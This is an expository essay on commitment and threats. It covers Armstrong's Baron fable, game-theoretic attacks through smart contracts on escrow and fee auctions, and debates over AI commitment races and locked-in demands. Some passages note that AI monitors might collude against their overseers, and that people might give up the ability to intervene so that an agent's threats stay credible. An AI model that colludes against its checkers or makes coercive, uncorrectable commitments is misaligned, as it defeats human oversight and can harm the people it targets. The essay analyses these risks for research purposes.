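How much a builder could achieve without a successor depends on which side of this dispute is right. If Kavka, Lewis and Parfit are right, a clear-headed agent will find it hard to make a ruinous threat credible just by resolving to carry it out, and may have to alter itself or hand over control. On Gauthier's later view, it can make modest threats as a matter of policy, but not apocalyptic ones. Because a machine needs no reason to carry out its instructions, it is free of these limits, but it also will not stop when the threat turns out to have been a mistake.

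### The Baron and the Acolyte

The captive might have survived if she had made an exception for threats issued by mistake. Gauthier answered that any exception might have made the disposition less useful to her. Someone who gives orders to a committed agent has the same difficulty, as a comic story by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates.

A Baron has a pile of love letters that would embarrass both him and his lover, the Countess. He gives them to an Acolyte, with strict instructions to publish them unless the Countess hands over a priceless vase. Before she can, one of her servants accidentally breaks the vase. The Acolyte publishes the letters as instructed, and both lovers suffer.

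The Acolyte did what the Baron had told him. The order allowed for two outcomes, that the Countess would give up the vase or that she would refuse, and the accident produced a third. By then publication could no longer gain the Baron anything, and both he and the Countess would have wanted to stop it, but an agent that ignores everyone's pleas after a refusal will also ignore them after an accident.

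The risk of accidents limits when such an order is worth giving. Suppose the vase is worth 100 silver pieces to the Baron, publication would cost him 400, and the Countess will certainly comply if she can. He gains on average only if the chance that she becomes unable to comply is below one in five. The worse the threatened act would be for him, the lower that chance must be for the order to be worth giving.

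The Baron could have told the Acolyte to do nothing if the vase no longer existed. The Countess might then have hidden it and blamed a servant, so the Acolyte would have needed a way to tell a real accident from a pretended one. If the Baron had instead let the Acolyte use his own judgement, the Countess would have had someone to plead with. And nobody could have listed every possible accident in advance.

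Later, the Baron tries to sell the Countess a winged sandal that matches one she already owns. He has spent 19.98 silver pieces on it and resolves to accept no less than 20. To bind himself, he publicly orders the Acolyte to kill his prized combat kangaroo if he fails to get that price. But the Countess has ruined her own sandal by washing it and no longer wants the other one. Instead of killing the kangaroo as ordered, the Acolyte rides away on it and becomes a highwayman.

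This time only loyalty bound the Acolyte to the order, and that was not enough because he had something to gain by disobeying. If the Countess had still wanted the sandal and had foreseen that he would desert, the order would have given her no reason to pay 20.

The order was also badly designed. Schelling's house buyer lost his bet only if he paid too much, so he could walk away without losing it. The Baron would lose the kangaroo if he sold too cheaply or didn't sell at all. Faced with a final offer of 19.99, he would have lost the kangaroo either way, and would have done better to take the money.

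One remedy for disloyalty is to choose an executor who would want to carry out the threat anyway. In the third season of the television series *24*, the president's ex-wife has evidence that could ruin him, but she cannot credibly threaten to reveal it because it would ruin her too. She sells it to his election opponent, who would gain by releasing it. The opponent can therefore credibly threaten to release it unless the president withdraws from the race. But the ex-wife loses control of the threat, since the opponent now decides what to demand.

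### Blackmail and hard bargaining

The plot with the letters looks like a clear case of blackmail. The Baron does something that would hurt him if it failed to influence the Countess, he does it to make her act in his favour, and she would prefer that he couldn't do it. In later episodes, Armstrong applies this description to cases that look more and more like ordinary business.

At first the Baron plans to buy the sandal from a shop and sell it to the Countess at an inflated price. He has no use for it, and she would prefer to buy it directly, so the description fits. It would also fit many merchants who buy goods only to resell them. Then he remembers that he already owns the shop and has ordered his staff to give its contents to charity. He cancels the donation, again only because he hopes to sell to the Countess. When a puppy chews up the sandal, he pays the god Hephaestus to make a new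 one. This adds a sandal to the world, but the Countess cannot commission her own while Hephaestus is busy.

The minimum price of 20 also fits the description, since the Baron would still profit at 19.99 and holds out only to make her pay more. He then realises that he left out the cost of the nights he could have spent with her, which brings his real cost to at least 200 silver pieces. The price now looks like a bargain, but he cannot recover what he has already spent, and he would still be better off selling the sandal for any amount than keeping it.

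Parfit's and Gauthier's definitions of a threat do not settle these cases. Parfit's test is whether the act would harm both sides, so refusing to sell at 19.99 is a threat, and so is a target's refusal to take less than $5 in the $10 split. Gauthier requires the act to be inappropriate on prudential, moral or legal grounds, so a farmer who says he will not help a neighbour unless she helps him is not threatening her. But turning down a profitable sale is imprudent, so the Baron's minimum price is still a threat under his definition.

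Another test is whether the target ends up worse off than if the other party had left her alone. Publishing the letters would clearly leave the Countess worse off, because nobody would have published them without the Baron's scheme. For the new sandal, the answer depends on whether she would have gone to Hephaestus herself. The Baron may not know this, and she has reason to exaggerate how likely that was.

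A threat-ignorer has to distinguish threats from firm prices, as do the refusal policies that writers on AI have since proposed. If she treats every firm price as a threat, she will turn down purchases that would benefit her. If she treats too few demands as threats, a blackmailer can present his demand as a price. Even doing nothing can be hard to classify. On his way to meet the Countess, the Baron feels ashamed and considers cancelling his order to the Acolyte and giving the Countess the sandal as a present. He decides against it, and Armstrong asks whether that decision is also blackmail.

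## Smart contracts that carry out threats automatically

Unlike the Acolyte, who deserted because he stood to gain by it, a simple computer program has no motive to desert. A smart contract is a program that can hold money, runs without its author's help and may be beyond its author's control. People have been able to publish such programs for about a decade, and they are the clearest existing example of a simple committed successor.

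### Programs that their authors cannot change

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, under rules that stop any one of them from rewriting it. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, the record contains payments and programs called smart contracts, which the same computers run. A smart contract might hold a buyer's money, for example, and release it to the seller when a file arrives. Anyone can read the contract's code, and nobody can edit it once it is on the blockchain.

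Schelling's house buyer bet a third party $5,000 that he would not pay more than $16,000, but the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. A smart contract could fix this weakness. If the buyer instead put the $5,000 into a contract that destroys the money when the price goes above $16,000, the seller would have nobody to pay. However, a smart contract directly controls only what is on the blockchain and relies on outside reports for everything else, including the price of the house.

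The owners of many smart contracts can change what the contracts do after publishing them. Ethereum's guide *Upgrading smart contracts* explains that a published program cannot change, but the code that runs when people use it can. A common method is to publish a permanent contract, called a proxy, that passes every request on to a second contract, which the owner can replace. As ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) points out, you can't tell what such a contract will do tomorrow by reading its code. A builder who wants to make a credible threat should therefore avoid a proxy, because a target who finds one knows that the builder can still back down.

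The people who run a blockchain can also overrule a contract if enough of them agree. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, recall the case of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in its code to take currency worth about $60 million. The people running Ethereum changed its software to undo the damage, and the blockchain split in two. The branch without the change continued as Ethereum Classic. People are unlikely to do this to stop a small threat, but they might do it to stop a ruinous one.

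### The coin game

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024), a commitment is "absolute" if it is irrevocable and can depend on what other players have committed to. The paper's simplest example is a game in which the target has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The builder can then trigger a nuclear explosion that kills them both.

| | Builder's payoff | Target's payoff |
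|---|---|---|
| **Target hands over the coin** | 1 | 0 |
| **Target keeps the coin and nothing happens** | 0 | 1 |
| **Target keeps the coin and the builder destroys everything** | −∞ | −∞ |

Without a contract, the target keeps the coin because it knows that the builder would not destroy itself over a coin it has already failed to get. The builder's payoff is 0 and the target's is 1. If the builder first publishes a contract that automatically triggers the annihilation unless the builder receives the coin, the target hands it over and the payoffs are reversed.

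The builder could write infinitely many contracts, but the only difference that matters to the other players is which of the builder's later moves a contract removes. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats a contract as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. In the coin game, the useful contract removes the builder's option of doing nothing after the target keeps the coin.

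The target might respond with its own contract that makes it impossible to hand over the coin. Between human negotiators, two such commitments could end in disaster. But the builder can write its contract to trigger the annihilation if the target publishes anything that would withhold the coin. A target who reads the builder's contract before committing itself then has no reason to publish such a contract.

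Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the difference with the letters of last resort, in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. An order to retaliate is an ordinary commitment. The commitment would become absolute if Britain could read its enemies' orders and announced that it would attack first unless those orders ruled out retaliation.

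The builder's contract can require the target to publish one particular contract, and check only whether the text matches. It therefore doesn't have to analyze any program the target might write, which no program can do in general.

If the target publishes its contract first, the result reverses, because the target can no longer hand over the coin and the builder gains nothing by threatening it.

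### Working out what the builder can force

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also gave a procedure for finding every outcome that the first player to commit can bring about. It starts at the end of the game, as backward induction does, but keeps a list of possible outcomes at each point instead of a single prediction. In a later version for two players, it has three rules:

1. At a final outcome, the list contains only that outcome.
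2. Where the target moves, an outcome on one branch stays on the list if the other branch's list contains something the target likes less. The builder can use the worse outcome as the penalty for taking the other branch.
3. Where the builder moves, the lists from both branches are joined. The builder can also add any outcome further down that the target prefers to something already on the list, because it can use the worse outcome to make the target commit to the moves that lead there.

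The builder then picks its favourite outcome from the list at the start of the game.

In the coin game, the builder moves last, after the target has kept the coin. By the third rule, the list at that point contains both peace and annihilation. One step earlier, the target chooses whether to hand over the coin. Handing it over stays on the list because keeping it could lead to annihilation, which is worse for the target. Keeping the coin in peace also stays, since the builder could choose not to threaten. Annihilation drops out because the target can always avoid it by giving up the coin. The builder prefers getting the coin, so it forces that outcome.

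### Two escrow contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach applied the procedure to two published designs for escrow, an arrangement that holds a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. They found that a seller could exploit one of the designs.

In that design, which is for digital goods, the buyer and seller each pay a deposit. The seller sends either the right item or a wrong one, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. In a dispute, the escrow contract compares the item with a digital fingerprint the seller supplied at the start, and whoever was dishonest loses their deposit. Suppose the item is worth $15 to the buyer, the price is $10 and each deposit is $3.

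| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Right item, buyer accepts** | $5 | $10 |
| **Right item, buyer disputes** | $2 | $10 |
| **Wrong item, buyer accepts** | −$10 | $10 |
| **Wrong item, buyer disputes** | $0 | −$3 |

Normally, the seller sends the right item and the buyer accepts it. But the seller could first publish a contract that sends the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer then gets $2 by making a false complaint and nothing by refusing, so it complains and loses its deposit.

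The attack works only because the buyer can commit too. If only the seller could commit, the buyer would be free to accept the right item when it arrived, and the seller's contract would achieve nothing. In this example, a deposit of $5 or more would also protect the buyer, since it would then gain nothing from a false complaint. But the full version of the design also lets the seller send garbage, and the threat to do so works no matter how large the deposit is.

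The seller gains nothing from the attack, since it gets $10 either way. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that indifferent players choose what is worse for others. A seller who could demand a side payment would have a stronger motive, but their model of the escrow does not include side payments.

The other design, which Schwartzbach had proposed earlier, resists the attack. It sends contested complaints to an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the price and the deposits are $10 and the arbiter is wrong one time in ten. A seller who forces a false complaint and then contests it gets $10 nine times in ten, but loses a $10 deposit the rest of the time. That averages $8, less than the $10 it would get from an honest sale.

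### Checking a game for such attacks

A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if letting players commit, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits before its rival chooses.

With two players who can see all earlier moves, testing for resilience is easy and takes two runs of the procedure, with a different player committing first each time. With more players, the test is much harder because a single contract can cut the game tree in exponentially many ways, and each further contract can depend on all of those cuts. When players cannot see all of each other's moves, Landis and Schwartzbach show that the test is at least as hard as the standard hard problems of computer science, even if only one player at a time can commit.

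This makes it difficult to prove that a design is safe. Attackers also cannot compute their best threat in general, but they need only one that works, and researchers have found several by hand. A game that resists attack when every player can commit also resists attack when fewer can, so the designer has to test only the case in which everyone can.

### Who commits first

A third player's ability to protect the target can depend on the order of commitments. In another of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, the builder moves first and goes left or right. If it goes left, a bystander chooses between outcomes A and B. If it goes right, the target chooses between C and D.

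| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Builder** | D | C | A | B |
| **Target** | C | A | D | B |
| **Bystander** | C | B | A | D |

Without contracts, the builder goes right and the target chooses C. If the builder commits first, it can threaten to go left unless the target commits to D. Going left would lead to B, the target's worst outcome, so the target gives in.

A bystander who commits before the builder can prevent this by committing to choose A instead of B if the builder makes that threat. The target prefers A to D, so it would refuse, and the builder would get A when it could have had C. But a bystander who commits last cannot prevent it. If the target had already refused, the bystander would have to carry out any commitment to A, and it prefers B, so it would not make one. The target can foresee this and gives in as before.

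On a blockchain, the first commitment is the contract that the network records first. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that whoever arranges the pending entries can read other people's and insert their own ahead of them. They expect AI agents to compete to commit first, for example by flooding the network to keep rival commitments from arriving. Committing first gives no advantage if neither side learns of the other's commitment in time, as can happen when two AI systems commit simultaneously.

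### A formal definition of extortion

Before smart contracts existed, *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studied players who commit one after another. Each player can make its action depend on the actions of those who commit later. The paper defines an extortion as a set of commitments in which every player has chosen the best one available, given the commitments already made.

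In one of their games, the target chooses top or bottom and the builder chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is the target's payoff.

| | Builder goes left | Builder goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Target goes top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Target goes bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

The builder always does better by going left, so the target goes top and each gets 2. A fixed commitment doesn't help the builder, since committing to left changes nothing and committing to right would give it only 1. But the builder can instead commit to going right if the target goes top and left if the target goes bottom. The target would then get 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it goes bottom and the builder gets 3.

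To find the best conditional commitment against one target, the builder starts with its own favourite outcome and picks the reply that would hurt the target most for every other move the target could make. If the target would still prefer one of those other moves, the builder tries its next favourite outcome. The target therefore always gets at least as much as it could get against the harshest replies.

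Harrenstein and colleagues prove that with two players and conditional commitments, it never hurts to commit first. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock will lose, but one who commits to playing whatever beats the opponent's move will always win. With three players, committing first can be a mistake. In their example, two players have the same interests, but only one is in a strong position to threaten the third. The weaker partner does better by committing last and letting the stronger one commit first.

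### Programs that cooperate

The same method can produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the builder commits first. It would most like to defect while the target cooperates, but it cannot force this, because the target would get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by defecting. It can secure its second choice, mutual cooperation, by committing to cooperate if the target does and defect otherwise.

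A builder that can commit to act at random can get a higher payoff, which turns what looked like a tool for cooperation back into a tool for extortion. Suppose the builder will defect if the target defects, but will cooperate slightly more than a third of the time if the target cooperates. The target then averages just over 1 by cooperating, which is still better than defecting, and the builder averages about 4.3.

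Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that cooperation does not depend on one player committing first. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. If both submit the same program, one that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The programs sustain cooperation in a single meeting, as the prospect of future meetings does in a long relationship.

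Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any combination of payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. In the $10 split, where each side can insist on $9 or settle, both players could submit a program that settles if the two programs match and insists on $9 if they don't. Neither could gain by switching programs, so the even split is stable. The same is true if both submit a program that gives player 1 $9 when the programs match. Readable programs therefore don't determine which division the players will choose.

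Tennenholtz's programs must also match exactly, so two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more tolerant program. It occasionally cooperates no matter what, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would act against it and does the same. The occasional unconditional move keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Others have proposed programs that renegotiate when their demands clash.

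Another approach uses mathematical proof. A program called DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the limit is large enough, two copies both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information led to more cooperation. They caution that this isn't always good, because AI systems that people have set to check each other might cooperate against those people.

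Someone has to be able to read these programs, whether they are meant for threats or for cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that involved chance. A target that misreads one contract in eight may defy a real threat because it mistakes it for a bluff.

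### Attacks on blockchains

The best-developed attack on a real system also combines cooperation with a threat. Blockchains record entries in batches called blocks, and users bid for space in the next one. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes how one user's contract can organise the others against the miner, who assembles the block and collects the bids.

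Suppose three users want two places, which they value at $6, $8 and $10. Normally, the $8 and $10 users each bid just over $6, and the miner earns about $12. The $10 user then publishes a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding slightly less, and bids just over $6 otherwise. If they comply, the $10 user gets a place for almost nothing and the other two draw lots for the second one.

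| | Normal auction | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **$6 user's average gain** | $0 | $3 |
| **$8 user's average gain** | $2 | $4 |
| **$10 user's gain** | $4 | $10 |
| **Miner's income** | $12 | almost $0 |

All three users are better off, so they comply. The builder threatens only to bid as it normally would, so this is a warning in Schelling's sense. The miner bears the loss. The attack fails if some users value a place so highly that they would rather pay for it than enter a lottery, although in a larger auction the builder could promise them free places. Landis and Schwartzbach show that Ethereum's fee system is vulnerable in theory when the blockchain is not too congested.

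A second attack targets someone exchanging one digital currency for another. Suppose the customer loses 10 percent of the trade's value for each block they wait. The first miner can then charge only about 10 percent, because the customer could wait for a later miner who charges nothing. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, show how the first miner could take the trade's full value. Its contract drops its own price to zero if any later miner asks for less than the full value. Undercutting then wins no customers, so the later miners may as well ask for the full value, and the customer has no better offer to wait for. The later miners earn nothing either way, but the first miner could pay them a small amount to cooperate.

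These attacks remain theoretical. Landis and Schwartzbach did not think anyone could carry out the exchange attack in 2024, partly because blockchains support only a limited set of instructions. None of these papers describes a case in which a smart contract won a concession by threatening its target. Programs do make large profits on blockchains by placing their own trades around other people's, but this exploits the order of transactions and requires no threat.

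Landis and Schwartzbach give the existing example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Ransomware resembles a committed successor because it makes the demand automatically. But the attacker loses almost nothing by leaving the files encrypted, so the victim has little reason to doubt the threat. The promise to restore the files after payment is easier to doubt.

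Some designers have begun to take binding commitments into account. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) studies a network that pays many separate providers to store data. It considers what would happen if a group of providers bound themselves in advance to a joint plan for cheating, possibly through a smart contract, and finds that groups of up to half the providers could gain only a limited amount.

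## Two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 percent

A blockchain gives everyone a single record of which contract came first. Two AI systems that bargain directly may have no such record, and each may need time to check what the other has done. DiGiovanni gives an example of this delay in the April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Neither can verify the other's lock-in until some time after it happens, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has. Their successors cannot both get 60 percent.

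### When locking in pays

DiGiovanni gives no payoffs for the example, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the AIs split the resource evenly if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, the other settles for the remaining 40 percent. If both do, they get nothing.

| | Second AI holds back | Second AI locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI holds back** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **First AI locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

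If the second AI locks in with probability *p*, the first AI averages 60 − 60*p* by locking in and 50 − 10*p* by holding back, so locking in is better when *p* is below 0.2.

The game is a form of Chicken. In one equilibrium the first AI locks in and the second holds back, and in another the roles are reversed. Nothing in the example determines which AI gets which role. If both follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to lock in with probability 0.2. Each then gets 48 on average, less than the 50 they would each get if both held back, and 4 percent of negotiations end in deadlock.

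The loss is small because 60 percent is not much more than half. With a larger demand, an AI does better by locking in even when the other AI is quite likely to do the same.

| Demand | Locking in pays if the other AI's chance of doing so is below | Chance of deadlock in equilibrium | What each AI expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| **75** | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| **90** | 80% | 64% | 18 |

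A more destructive conflict can raise both AIs' expected payoffs, because they risk it less often. Suppose the demand is 60 again, but a clash leads to a war that leaves each AI 50 worse off than getting nothing. Locking in is then the better choice only if *p* is below 0.1. In equilibrium the AIs clash 1 percent of the time and each expects 49, slightly more than before.

All these figures depend on each AI correctly judging how likely the other is to lock in. Suppose again that a clash leaves them with nothing, and that each sees a 10 percent chance that the other will lock in. Each then expects 54 from locking in and 49 from holding back, so both lock in and both get nothing. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni warns against assuming that intelligent agents will avoid conflict because it leaves everyone worse off, since each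 may have judged the risk worth taking beforehand.

### Promising to withdraw

Each AI could try to avoid this conflict by telling its successor to demand 60 percent but back down if it verifies that the other side has locked in an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni argues that an AI may be reluctant to do this, because an opponent who knows that the successor will back down can exploit it by demanding more.

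In the illustration, the withdrawal clause recreates the original problem. If both successors have the clause, both back down and can split the resource evenly. If only one has it, that successor gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither has it, both get nothing. These payoffs are the same as in the first table, except that the choice to lock in is replaced by the choice to leave out the clause. An AI that knows it is facing a successor with the clause can also demand more than 60, such as 90, which leaves the other side with 10.

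An AI could also read the other's commitment before making its own. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) explains why this can also leave it worse off. Alice and Bob are two AIs, and Alice has registered her bargaining program on a server that both trust. Bob can avoid a clash by reading the program before he commits. But Alice knows that Bob would probably read it only if he meant to adapt to it, so she has reason to make the program demand more if he has read it.

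Suppose Bob expects the program to demand 90 if he looks, and either 50 or 60 if he doesn't. Looking gets him 10, while committing to 50 without looking gets him 50 if Alice's program also demands 50 and nothing if it demands 60. He does better not to look if he thinks the chance of a demand of 50 is above one in five. Alice may be unable to write a program that detects whether Bob has looked, but she can get the same result by watching the server and locking in a high demand once he has.

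The AIs might deal with the delay by agreeing to a waiting period before any lock-in binds. When the period ends, each would see what the other has pending and decide whether to confirm its own demand. This would catch accidental clashes, but each AI might then race to confirm its demand before the other does. The arrangement would also work only if neither AI could lock in a demand outside it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate to AI agents. Human supervisors who could have prevented a deadlock between two clashing demands may therefore have given up the ability to step in so that they could win the negotiation.

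### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo described the general problem in 2019. It arises between agents that choose only by expected consequences. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. Each knows that the other will yield to a commitment already in place, so each wants to commit first.

Concern for reputation normally discourages agents from giving in to threats. Even an agent that cares only about consequences will refuse to hand its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if it expects that paying would invite more bullying. This restraint weakens when a single threat is bad enough to outweigh all the future ones, or when the agent doubts that anyone else will be around to exploit its weakness. Kokotajlo also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who fortunately could not commit herself to doing it.

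As in the $10 split, an AI commits "first" if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of which one acted earlier. Suppose verifying a lock-in takes an hour. If one AI locks in its demand at noon and the other does so at 12:30, the first gains nothing from being earlier, because the second did not yet know of the first's commitment.

An agent can also learn about a commitment without observing it. The AI safety researcher Martín Soto points out that thinking about an opponent's likely actions or incentives can reveal enough to make an agent give way. An AI that works out that its opponent will demand 60 percent is in much the same position as one that has seen the demand. An AI may therefore want to commit before it has thought very hard about its opponent.

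Kokotajlo gives the same reply to the objection that an intelligent AI would not make such stupid commitments. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. They may therefore commit while they still know less than the people who can now see the danger.

### Two ideas of fairness

Commitments can clash even if neither side wants more than it considers fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a while about commitment races and then alter themselves to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

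The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got from any deal. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the first can use all of it but the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could have got.

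If the first AI follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, the first asks for 67 and the second for 50. Each treats its own demand as fair and the other's as attempted bullying, so both carry out the punishment. If they had swapped rules, they would have asked for 50 and 33, and there would have been enough for both.

The AIs might have avoided the war by making an exception for opponents with a different but reasonable idea of fairness. Kokotajlo agrees that exceptions help, but thinking of all the right ones can take a long time. While an agent is thinking, it may realise that certain opponents will threaten it whatever it does. If it is a coward, it will then make an exception for them too, and they will win.

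### Do only foolish agents race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. If someone demanded $6 of a $10 split, he would agree only some of the time, just rarely enough that the other party would gain nothing by demanding more than $5. An opponent could not get around this policy by committing earlier, so it would have no reason to race.

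Kokotajlo largely accepts that a rational agent would act this way. By his definition, Yudkowsky's agent does not care only about consequences, since it turns down money because of how the offer came about. He is less sure that the AIs people build will behave this way. Their designers may use a textbook decision theory, under which an agent takes the best option available. That works well when an agent is acting alone, and an AI might learn it in training and keep it until it was already in a race.

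Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, doubts that anyone has a solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai could not see how to turn his reasoning into a general decision theory. Dai thought it just as plausible that everyone would try to win the race by being as clever as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing what a solution would have to look like, and agreed that there was a basic problem he did not know how to resolve.

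The disagreement is about whether opponents will adapt to a policy of refusing unfair demands. Yudkowsky's policy removes the reward for demanding $6, which deters anyone who chooses a demand in response to the policy. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* questions whether opponents will choose their demands that way. An agent with a fair policy deliberately doesn't base that policy on what others demand, to avoid being exploited. Its opponents may reason the same way and demand 60 percent no matter what policy they meet.

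Soto made a similar objection in the discussion with Yudkowsky. An opponent with a different idea of fairness could punish others more the further their idea was from its own. Anyone who adapted to that opponent would have to adopt its idea of fairness, just as anyone who adapted to Yudkowsky would have to adopt his. Yudkowsky said he would refuse such an opponent, so it would gain nothing. Soto pointed out that whoever refused would lose money too.

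Kokotajlo has since become more optimistic. A threat is worth preparing only if enough of its likely targets will give in, and he does not expect AIs to start out caring only about consequences unless someone designs them that way. They will probably have inherited or learned some resistance to exploitation, as people have. If most targets resist, an AI that makes aggressive commitments will mainly end up in damaging fights. He still considers the risk high enough to make the problem one of his main priorities.

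### Refusing to look

Like Schelling, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth concluded that a target can defend itself by making sure it never learns of a commitment. In Chicken, a driver wearing a blindfold can't see the opponent throw out the steering wheel, so the opponent gains nothing by doing it. Wentworth suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. If both drivers had blindfolds and scanners, they would be back in the ordinary game, and neither would have a reason to throw out the wheel.

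One AI could cut itself off from news of the other's lock-in and insist on 50 percent. If the other AI knows this, it will expect to get nothing by demanding 60 percent, and will settle for 50. But if the other AI has already locked in its demand, or doesn't learn in time that the first has cut itself off, they both get nothing.

Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is also a commitment, because the driver binds himself to act on what he already believes. A driver with a scanner can still react if there is no beep, and may swerve, so he will lose to a blindfolded driver who has left his scanner at home and goes straight ahead. Both drivers may leave their scanners behind in the hope of winning this way, and then they crash. Wentworth answered that going without a scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it, so the blindfolded driver still has to get a message through.

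An AI might also need a blindfold only for a while. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an agent that wants to follow a sophisticated conditional program but can't yet prove to others that it will. In the meantime, an opponent might commit to a high demand in the hope of influencing it. The agent can discourage this by blocking information about such commitments until its own program is credible. The danger is that both agents will do this at once and then find that their programs are incompatible.

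### Whether raw power matters more

One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay accepted the argument but doubted that it was very important. A threat can win concessions worth no more than the harm threatened. A builder too weak to do much harm can't demand much, while one far stronger than the target probably needs little that the target could concede. On this view, threats matter mainly between parties of similar strength, or when destroying things is much easier than creating them.

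Kokotajlo agreed that power is generally more useful than bargaining skill, and that one AI might become so dominant that commitments hardly mattered. But wherever agents can make commitments, they will still face pressure to make them too early and will take more risk than is good for them as a group. The commenter's second exception may also be important. The threatener on Parfit's island was otherwise no stronger than his captive, but one bomb was enough to make her work for him.

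Another commenter suggested that the race is really for knowledge, because an agent that can better predict the consequences of its commitments will make better ones. But knowledge can also be a disadvantage. If an ignorant agent commits to war unless it gets its way, a well-informed coward will give in because it knows about the commitment and understands what will happen if it refuses.

### Acting as if one had not learned

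Some writers expect advanced AIs to escape the race by being "updateless". An updateless agent does whatever would have seemed best before it received its latest information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, provided they predict you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only costs you money, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

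An updateless agent doesn't need to make commitments in advance, because when a threat arrives it can act as though it had committed earlier. DiGiovanni accepts in the 2023 essay that this could prevent commitments made only through carelessness. For example, an AI that had never considered the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could take it into account when it met an opponent who used it. But two updateless agents would still each refuse to let their demand depend on the other's. They would be playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and each would insist on 60 percent if it thought the other was likely to give way.

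Soto regards learning about an opponent as an unavoidable trade-off. It lets an agent avoid a clash, but it also gives the opponent a way to influence the agent. Agents will have to decide which facts to learn, and they may decide differently because they started with different beliefs.

It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. Soto compares an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on a first estimate, and suspects that more cautious agents may survive longer. But cautious agents may lose most of what they own to opponents who exploit them. Soto doubts that most superintelligences would settle on the same approach and coordinate easily.

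Greater intelligence might not help much, because the opponent would have more of it too. Soto notes that as a machine gets better at Go, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. More capable AIs will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

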